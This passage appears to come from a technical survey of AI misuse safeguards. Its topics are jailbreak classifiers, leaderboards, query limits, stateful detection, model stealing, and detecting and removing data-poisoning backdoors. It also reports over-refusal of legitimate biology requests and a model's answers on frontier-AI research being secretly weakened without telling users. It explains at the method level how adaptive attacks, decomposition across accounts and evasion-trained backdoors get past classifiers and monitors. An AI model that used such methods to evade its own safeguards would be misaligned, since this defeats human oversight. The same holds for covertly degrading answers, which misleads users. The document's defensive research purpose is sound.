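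*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) succeeds the original Constitutional Classifiers. Its main classifier reads an answer together with the conversation, because an answer written in code words can look harmless by itself. Running this classifier on everything would take too much computation, so a lighter check examines all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. If the lighter check added 1% to the computation, the main classifier added 50%, and one exchange in 100 needed both, the average overhead would be 1.5%. The lighter check can be a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations that the model has already computed.

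The full system used one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the conversation classifier on all traffic, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found it highly resistant to universal jailbreaks.

A model can refuse few requests overall and still refuse a large share of those from particular users. Biologists make up a small share of Claude's users but ask many of the questions that resemble dangerous ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless but borderline. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts in October 2026 and about 57% after a change in early November. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in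 August because of false positives, but continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested. A defence that stops an old attack may only counter a feature that attack relied on, such as gibberish or an exact sequence of characters. Jain and colleagues note that, for image classifiers too, attackers have so far broken the methods for detecting altered images.

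Evaluators therefore need to use adaptive attacks. If a defence includes a filter, they should search for inputs that get past both the filter and the model. They should also report how many attempts and how much computation the attacker had, because a limited search can make a weak defence look strong.

*aiXamine* (2026) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It scores models from 0 to 100 for robustness against several jailbreaks. One of them, PAIR, uses another language model to revise the prompt after each refusal:

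| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20.0 |

Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 look equally safe when tested with fixed jailbreaks, but their PAIR scores differ clearly. PAIR scores can still understate the risk for a model with public weights, such as Qwen3.5. An attacker could also use gradients, write the start of the model's answer or retrain the model, and PAIR doesn't test these attacks.

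Outside testers can attack one layer at a time if the developer gives them access. OpenAI says it made custom configurations for the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring system by hand and with automated methods. OpenAI then used these jailbreaks to improve the monitoring. If the improved system catches the same jailbreaks, the repair worked, but new attacks are needed to test whether it generalises.

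### Tests of current models

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the protections of four leading commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, fake authority and encoded text, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker designed the other 500.

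Each attack was first tested on eight requests per area, and only attacks that worked on at least half of them went on to larger tests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area in the larger tests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
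| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The automatic judge's errors are far too small to explain the difference. In a check against 600 human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes, so the true numbers for Grok and Gemini may be higher. Expertise helped a great deal against both models. On Grok, more than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones.

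The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking. The averages divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found, many of which were variations on the same idea. When Timm and colleagues instead modelled an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, the cost for Gemini was $307 to $581, depending on the area, excluding biology, where they found no universal jailbreak. The figure for Claude and GPT is a statistical lower bound from a search that found nothing. Grok and Gemini have the same bound in biology, so it reflects the size of the search and can't be used to tell which of these models is safest.

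*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates the results by claiming that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok in every area. In the technical results, an attack needed to succeed in only one area, and no attack was universal on Grok in biology.

The comparison also tested only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust a prompt based on the target's responses or gradients, including greedy coordinate gradient, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The result therefore shows that Claude and GPT are well protected against known techniques and their combinations, but not how they would do against an adaptive attacker. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government had restricted access to Fable 5 a month earlier because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restriction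 after a fix. Anthropic loosened the biology blocks after FAR.AI's test, so the July result may not apply to the current version.

Timm and colleagues credit the two stronger models' results to more than a year of work on layered defences, but they couldn't switch off individual layers to see which mattered. Other models have much weaker protection. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so anyone who runs it can also leave out any separate classifiers.

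FAR.AI's test doesn't cover the models released that autumn. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using jailbreaks with one or more turns of conversation:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's results, because one successful attempt isn't the same as a universal jailbreak. The chance of success is low for a single attempt but can grow with repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Account bans and rate limits could stop some attackers before they made that many.

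In a November 2026 Gray Swan competition with 24 models, the attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives rare results for individual layers of defence. SecureBio asked the models for help with evading biological screening. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with all their production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the weakness in the model's own training.

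## Do restricted access and query limits stop attackers?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the weights private, return answers without token probabilities, and cap the number of queries. These restrictions work best against attackers who have to search for an adversarial input by testing candidates on the target model.

### What each restriction takes away

Without the weights, an attacker can't compute gradients. The greedy coordinate gradient attack uses gradients to narrow 640,000 possible token swaps to a shortlist of 5,120, so a search without them has to test many more bad candidates. The attacker also can't retrain the model or run it without the company's filters.

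Token probabilities can partly replace gradients, because they show small improvements even when the model still refuses. Suppose a change to a prompt raises the probability of a compliant opening from 0.1% to 0.2%. An attacker who sees only text would need over 20,000 answers to each version of the prompt to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

OpenAI and Google restricted a signal of this kind in 2024, after researchers used it to steal part of a model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack on the last layer, which turns an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, the scores can't all vary independently. After about h prompts, the scores for any new prompt are a weighted sum of scores the attacker has already seen. The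 attacker can find h by counting the prompts it takes to reach that point, and can recover the layer's weights in an equivalent form from the same data.

OpenAI's service returned probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to the score of any token. The researchers used the bias to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, along with a fixed token for comparison. Each query gave them four scores, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that doing the same for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

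Both companies then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest, as one defence, stopping users from combining the bias with probabilities, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. The attack still works without probabilities, but the most efficient method then needs 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing the bias as well would stop the attack, but developers who use it to control a model's output would lose that option.

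### The arithmetic of a query limit

A query limit leaves the attacker with fewer attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Attempts per account | Accounts | Total attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 63% |
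| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 99% |

Cutting the limit from 1,000 attempts to 100 greatly reduces the risk from an attacker with one account, but an attacker who opens ten accounts has the original 63% chance of success again. A limit on each account therefore gives little protection unless new accounts are expensive or hard to open.

Queries can be very cheap. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search by the UK AI Security Institute that learned from each query only whether a classifier had blocked it. Against the Constitutional Classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, the search took 660,000 queries and cost $330. Against the classifier that screened prompts for GPT-5, it took 800,000 queries and cost $210. The attacks it found also worked on new questions about biological misuse, although the researchers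 needed a separate handwritten jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals.

Withholding probabilities evidently doesn't prevent such a search, but limits on accounts might. Davies and colleagues used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect so many blocked queries would get an ordinary account banned. If a company had closed each account after 1,000 queries, the search against Claude would have needed 660 accounts. The method also took months to develop, and the $330 doesn't include that time.

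### Repeated attempts are not independent

The table assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured what happens in practice. For each of 159 harmful requests, they made random changes to the text, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, until the model gave a harmful answer or they had tried 10,000 versions.

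A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With repeated attempts using altered versions, 41% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. More than a fifth still hadn't succeeded after 10,000 attempts because some requests are much harder than others. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the success rate would have risen from 41% after 100 attempts to 99.5% after 1,000.

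This makes a query limit less effective than the simple calculation implies. Cutting the limit from 10,000 attempts to 100 would only have halved the attack's success on Claude, because the easy requests succeed early. On GPT-4o, half of the requests succeeded within 100 attempts, for $9.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the results:

−log(success rate) = a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b depend on the model. Fitting the curve to the two Claude figures gives a b of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halves the left-hand side. The fitted curve gives a success rate of about 62% after 1,000 attempts. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the results for text at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

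*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why the combined curve rises so slowly. The chance of failing on any one request shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but a collection contains many requests with a tiny chance of success per attempt, and these account for most of the remaining failures once the easier ones have succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the combined curve is a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the measured range are uncertain.

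Attempts also have to differ from one another. When Hughes and colleagues repeated unaltered requests at a temperature of zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, 500 attempts were hardly better than one. Altering the text still helped at an ordinary temperature. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it raised the success rate after 500 attempts to 24%, 3.5 times the rate for unaltered text. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends that researchers report how many different answers the attempts produced.

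An attacker who learns from each attempt can do much better than one who guesses. In a test by Davies and colleagues on a simple classifier, a search that learned from each attempt finished in 25,000 to 30,000 queries, while random guessing never succeeded. The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends on their method as well as on the model.

### Detecting a search from its queries

An attacker searching for an adversarial input usually sends many similar queries. Stateful detection looks for this pattern by comparing each query with earlier ones, whereas an ordinary filter judges each prompt or conversation separately.

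Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for image classifiers. A neural network, E, turns each image into a short list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. For each new image x, the detector finds the k most similar images that the same user has sent, x₁ to xₖ, and computes the average distance:

d(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

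If the average distance is below a threshold, the company can close the account. For example, the three nearest images might be at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 during an attack, an average of 0.2, while an ordinary user's unrelated photographs might average 5. A threshold of 1 would separate the two. Chen and colleagues measure the defence by how many accounts an attacker has to open before succeeding, assuming that each account requires a resource such as a valid phone number or credit card.

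Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, but accept that a real service may need a lower rate. At 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent. Some honest users also send very similar images, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera.

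*Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, partly because it cleared its records after each detection. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore continue the attack. Blacklight's detector reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints, which makes it practical to compare queries from all users.

Both detectors did well against attackers who did not adapt to them. Feng and Hooda (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested an adaptive attack that first learned how a detector behaved and then adjusted its queries. On several image collections, attack success rates against recent stateful defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100%.

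### Stateful detection for language models

The comparison is harder with text because an attacker can phrase the same request in many ways, and thousands of honest users may ask similar questions. Researchers have still tested stateful detection on language models, mostly in 2026.

One use is to catch an attacker who splits a harmful task into pieces that look harmless and sends them from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, began by building such an attack to test defences. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity tasks alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only part of the task. An ordinary monitor, which reads one agent's work at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

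One stateful monitor groups similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitoring and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which matters for a service with millions of users. An earlier test, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), found that attackers could often evade a stateful monitor by splitting up their task.

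In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design against attackers searching for a jailbreak. They used 35 harmful requests and searched with both the UK institute's method and PAIR, in which a language model revises the prompt. The attackers learned only whether the defence had blocked each query.

| Search method | Success against an ordinary classifier | Success with stateful detection added | Success after adapting the attack |
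|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's method | 77% | 0% | 97–100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% |

The adapted attacks either kept the defence from grouping their queries or misled the model that judged each group. They succeeded at least 89% of the time even when the attacker had to guess how the defence measured similarity. Sabolić and colleagues built the defence from general-purpose models, so a defence with specially trained classifiers might do better. They also tested only defences that group queries by similarity.

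Even without an attack, the stateful defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the ordinary classifier. An attacker can raise this false-positive rate by getting the defence to treat a popular subject as suspicious. The researchers raised it by 5.2 percentage points with 250 queries, or 0.1% of all traffic.

A stateful defence has even less information when the service can't tell which accounts belong to the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied this case with 91 harmful tasks, which took an average of about four separate requests each. Honest users make the same individual requests for other reasons. If the service can't distinguish the attacker's requests from honest ones, blocking 1% of the honest requests also blocks 1% of the attacker's. The attacker then gets all four answers about 96% of the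 time (0.99⁴), and almost always if they can retry a blocked request.

The experiments gave similar results. Sun and colleagues allowed each defence to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Each of the ten defences either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

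*TwinGate* (2026) reports more encouraging results: its defence beat earlier ones against tasks split across requests, even when the service couldn't trace who sent each request. Sun and colleagues tested an adapted version of TwinGate alongside other defences against attackers who could retry, and found none good enough. They conclude that a service needs further controls, such as a reliable way to link accounts or a real cost for opening new ones.

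### Attacks that need few queries or none

An attacker can run the entire search for an adversarial suffix on an open model, where gradients are available and no one counts queries, and send the target only the finished suffix. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-query attack and state that their detector can't catch it. Success varies greatly between targets, as the evidence on transfer shows, but trying 50 suffixes takes only 50 queries, which a limit of 100 would allow.

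Keeping a model's weights private is therefore less useful when a similar model is public. An attacker might also create a similar model by training one on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues found that attacks transfer better from a model that imitates the target. AI Safety Newsletter reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. The accusation concerned copying, not jailbreaks, but if it is accurate, limits on access didn't stop Alibaba from collecting more than enough answers to train an imitator.

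An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection may not need an account. The victim's assistant reads the planted text, so any query limit applies to the victim.

None of these restrictions affects data poisoning either, because withholding weights or probabilities doesn't change what the model has already learned. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with file paths, an honest customer's ordinary request could activate the backdoor. Checking that customer's identity wouldn't prevent this, and neither would a query limit, since a single query could be enough.

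### Access control in 2026

According to GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), leading developers apply two kinds of safeguard when they deploy a model: monitoring and access control. Monitoring requires a company to keep records of what its customers do. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this has "real costs for us with customers".

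Stateful detection can catch people with many accounts only if it pools the records of all users, which adds to the privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues made the same objection in 2024 to limiting how often users could apply a bias to one prompt.

Access control lets a company offer different versions of a model to different people. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer, so Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme gives legitimate security experts tiered access to more capable and more permissive models.

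Verification makes a ban harder to evade, because the attacker can't return with just a new email address. It also lets security researchers do work that the general version would block. But a thief who takes over a verified account gets a model with fewer safeguards, so these accounts need better protection than ordinary ones.

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 much less selectively. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction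 on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because every other model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and it says the government's order gave no specific details of the concern. If its account is right, the suspension denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere, and every honest user lost access for more than two weeks.

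Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block an adaptive attack. The classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

According to AI Safety Newsletter, OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners in June, at the government's request, and said this shouldn't become the normal procedure.

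Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the aim is to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause should protect the new models from jailbreaks by the public while it lasts, because the public can't query them. It doesn't protect models that are already available, and it also makes honest users wait for the new ones.

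Some restrictions are hard for users to notice. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier language models and didn't tell users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). A researcher who received a weakened answer could easily take it for an ordinary mistake and draw the wrong conclusion about the model or their own experiment. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Willison (2026), a software developer, would have preferred the company to drop it entirely.

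Account bans also make attacks harder to study, because researchers' queries look like an attacker's. Davies and colleagues could make hundreds of thousands of queries only because their accounts were exempt from bans. An independent researcher without an exemption could lose access partway through a test and never find the weakness, while an attacker willing to open hundreds of accounts could carry on.

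## Can poisoned data and backdoors be found and removed?

A defender against data poisoning can look for poison in the training data, look for its effects in the trained model, or limit what the model can do. Someone who downloads a finished model rarely has the training data. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that even the company that trained the model may not have the poisoned examples, because the attacker could have deleted them afterwards.

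### Filtering the training data

A developer first chooses where to get text. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web pages. The developer can also record each document's provenance (where it came from and when). If one document later turns out to be poisoned, these records let the developer find everything else from the same site.

Developers also remove duplicates, which would reduce 250 copies of a poisoned page to one. An attacker can easily avoid this by using a language model to word each document differently. Hu and colleagues' 10,000 topics and 50 writing styles allow 500,000 different documents about the same false rule.

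That leaves filters, which score each document and discard the suspicious ones. Suppose 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches all 250 but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents, or about 100,000. Only about one flagged document in 400 is then poisoned. A person checking one flagged document a minute would need about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work, to finish.

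The developer can discard every flagged document without checking it, though. This removes only 0.1% of the data, which hardly matters unless the filter mostly flags something rare and useful, such as security manuals. False positives are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know whether there was an attack and what the trigger was.

For prevention, the share of poison that the filter misses matters more. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, 250 documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not, so removing 60% of the 250 might have been enough. But an attacker who expects a filter can write more documents. To get 250 past a filter that catches 90% of the poison, the attacker would need to write 2,500, or 25,000 if the filter catches 99%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison.

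Filters can only catch poisoned documents that have a detectable feature. Random tokens have high perplexity, imitation chats contain template markers, and a rare trigger may appear in many otherwise unrelated documents. Varied ordinary prose has none of these features, and Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger works without a rare string. But their documents all contained the web address of the attacker's script, so a developer could look for obscure addresses that appear on many unrelated sites. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't help against a false fact, which an attacker can word differently every time.

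### Reconstructing the trigger

Once a model is trained, a defender who has its weights can search for an input that sets off the backdoor. This works best on classifiers with a few possible outputs, because the defender can check each output for a small change to the input that forces it. A language model has far too many possible outputs and triggers to search this way.

Gradient searches can also miss the planted trigger because ordinary jailbreaks produce the same behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that, in tests on backdoored models, greedy coordinate gradient found such jailbreaks but never the trigger. A method that also used the curvature of the loss (how the gradient itself changes) recovered it 42% of the time.

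The researchers assumed that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They argue that this assumption is unavoidable because every model responds to countless harmless "triggers", such as an instruction to answer in Spanish.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner developed at Microsoft that tries to do without this knowledge. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples:

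1. Give the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score their effects on the model. Keep the ten best candidates.
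4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate. Flag the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The tokens of the question pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, the model's usual answer becomes improbable, and the entropy of its output falls. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities:

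H = −Σ p log p

If four tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy H is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, H is 0.17. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence brings H close to zero.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-output models. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

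| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT works only for fixed outputs, and ICLScan works only if the defender knows the target behaviour. Microsoft's scanner can search without being given the trigger or the behaviour, but its final step depends on a guess about the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a similarity score to detect fixed outputs and a code-analysis tool to detect insecure code. Detecting a political bias would require another test.

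Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Zero errors in 13 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 20%. Even at a 1% rate, most alarms would be false in a large public collection where few models have backdoors.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate versions. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different words can set off a backdoor. Some of those words may simply work as jailbreaks, since careless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general.

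All 47 backdoored models in Microsoft's test had one of two behaviours taken from *Sleeper Agents*, and the researchers had made 45 of the models themselves. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner finds other kinds of backdoor. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a trigger can also be a set of small strings scattered through a conversation, or the fine-tuning of the model. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss some types and can't examine models whose weights are private.

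The scanner also assumes that the backdoor came from fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor would be a harder test, because it came from varied pretraining text and responds to a family of paths.

### Reading the model's activations

A defender can also check a model's internal activations for signs of a backdoor while it reads a prompt. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a simple detector for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model two texts that asked whether it was a helpful AI, one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text to get a direction. The detector scores a new prompt by how far the activation at its last token extends along this direction, and a high score is a warning that the model is about to misbehave.

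The detector built from this single pair of texts had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers built the detector without using the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It worked across several models and two behaviours, and it found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

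But much less relevant questions worked almost as well. Pairs of true and false answers to factual questions reached 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The backdoors evidently changed the activations so much that many detectors could find them. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how the researchers had inserted them.

Later results support that warning. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the detector and tested it on other backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Two versions of the detector had AUROCs of 40% to 74%, depending on the model. Some of the backdoors only made a model misjudge the sentiment of a text, so a detector built from questions about harmful intent was less likely to catch them.

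Mahmoud and colleagues' own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. They ran a clean model and its backdoored version on the same prompts and noted which features changed most. A classifier trained on the features of a jailbreak backdoor scored 60% to 81% on backdoors it had not been trained to detect. This is better than the simple detector on most models, but it would still raise many false alarms in a service where triggers are rare.

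A detector can also fail because it measures the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model that acquired a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that a Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. When the model was about to write French, ordinary language detectors still classified its activations as English through the middle and later layers.

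These detectors have to see the trigger in a prompt, so they are better for monitoring a model in use than for checking it beforehand. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a check that can work without it. They train a clean public model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and add up the differences over all the layers:

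score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

One of the backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. An ordinary mention of the books didn't set it off, but the group of prompts about Harry Potter still ranked first among 518 groups, so a defender who saw the ranking would know where to look.

The method gave some signal on all eight backdoored models in the study, including four made by other people. But the researchers had placed a few groups of prompts close to the triggers by hand, which made the test easier. The method is much weaker when the trigger is a random-looking string, because such a string has no related topics that could reveal it.

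When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorised poison. Their method strengthened these signs, so the two methods may work better together.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean one's:

| Strength of the evasion | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor appears when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter prompts |
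|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it, but the figures are less reassuring. A defender who reads only the top ten groups would miss the backdoor at all three strengths, and a backdoor that works 48% of the time is still useful to an attacker who gets several chances.

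### Training the backdoor away

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to overwrite it by training the model further on clean data. This has weakened some backdoors but left others almost intact.

Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to find without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers looked for prompts that produced the harmful behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. Some models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely. Microsoft's scanner works better when a backdoor also responds to approximate versions of its trigger, so scanning a model before this kind of training would probably work better than scanning it afterwards.

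According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a targeted version of latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the defender did not know the trigger. The defender still has to choose which harmful behaviour to train against. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using a known backdoor to remove unknown ones, on the theory that backdoors share internal mechanisms.

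Mahmoud and colleagues used the same theory to prevent backdoors from forming. They found five features that changed in at least two of three backdoors, then suppressed those features while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of the jailbreak backdoor fell from 95% to 3%. They also tested a backdoor that gave unsafe advice for certain countries, which they had not used to choose the features. Its success rate fell from 89% to 2% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 32% to 29% on Gemma 3 4B. Developers don't need to know the trigger to use this defence, but they must control the fine-tuning, and the defence can't repair a model that is already poisoned.

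Finding a feature that responds to the trigger isn't enough to remove the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of them had no control over what the model then wrote.

Researchers can measure whether removal worked because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. Defenders usually don't know the trigger, and they can't tell from a model's good behaviour on ordinary prompts whether the backdoor is gone or dormant. If a scan finds a backdoor, replacing the model with an earlier or independently trained one is safer than trying to repair it.

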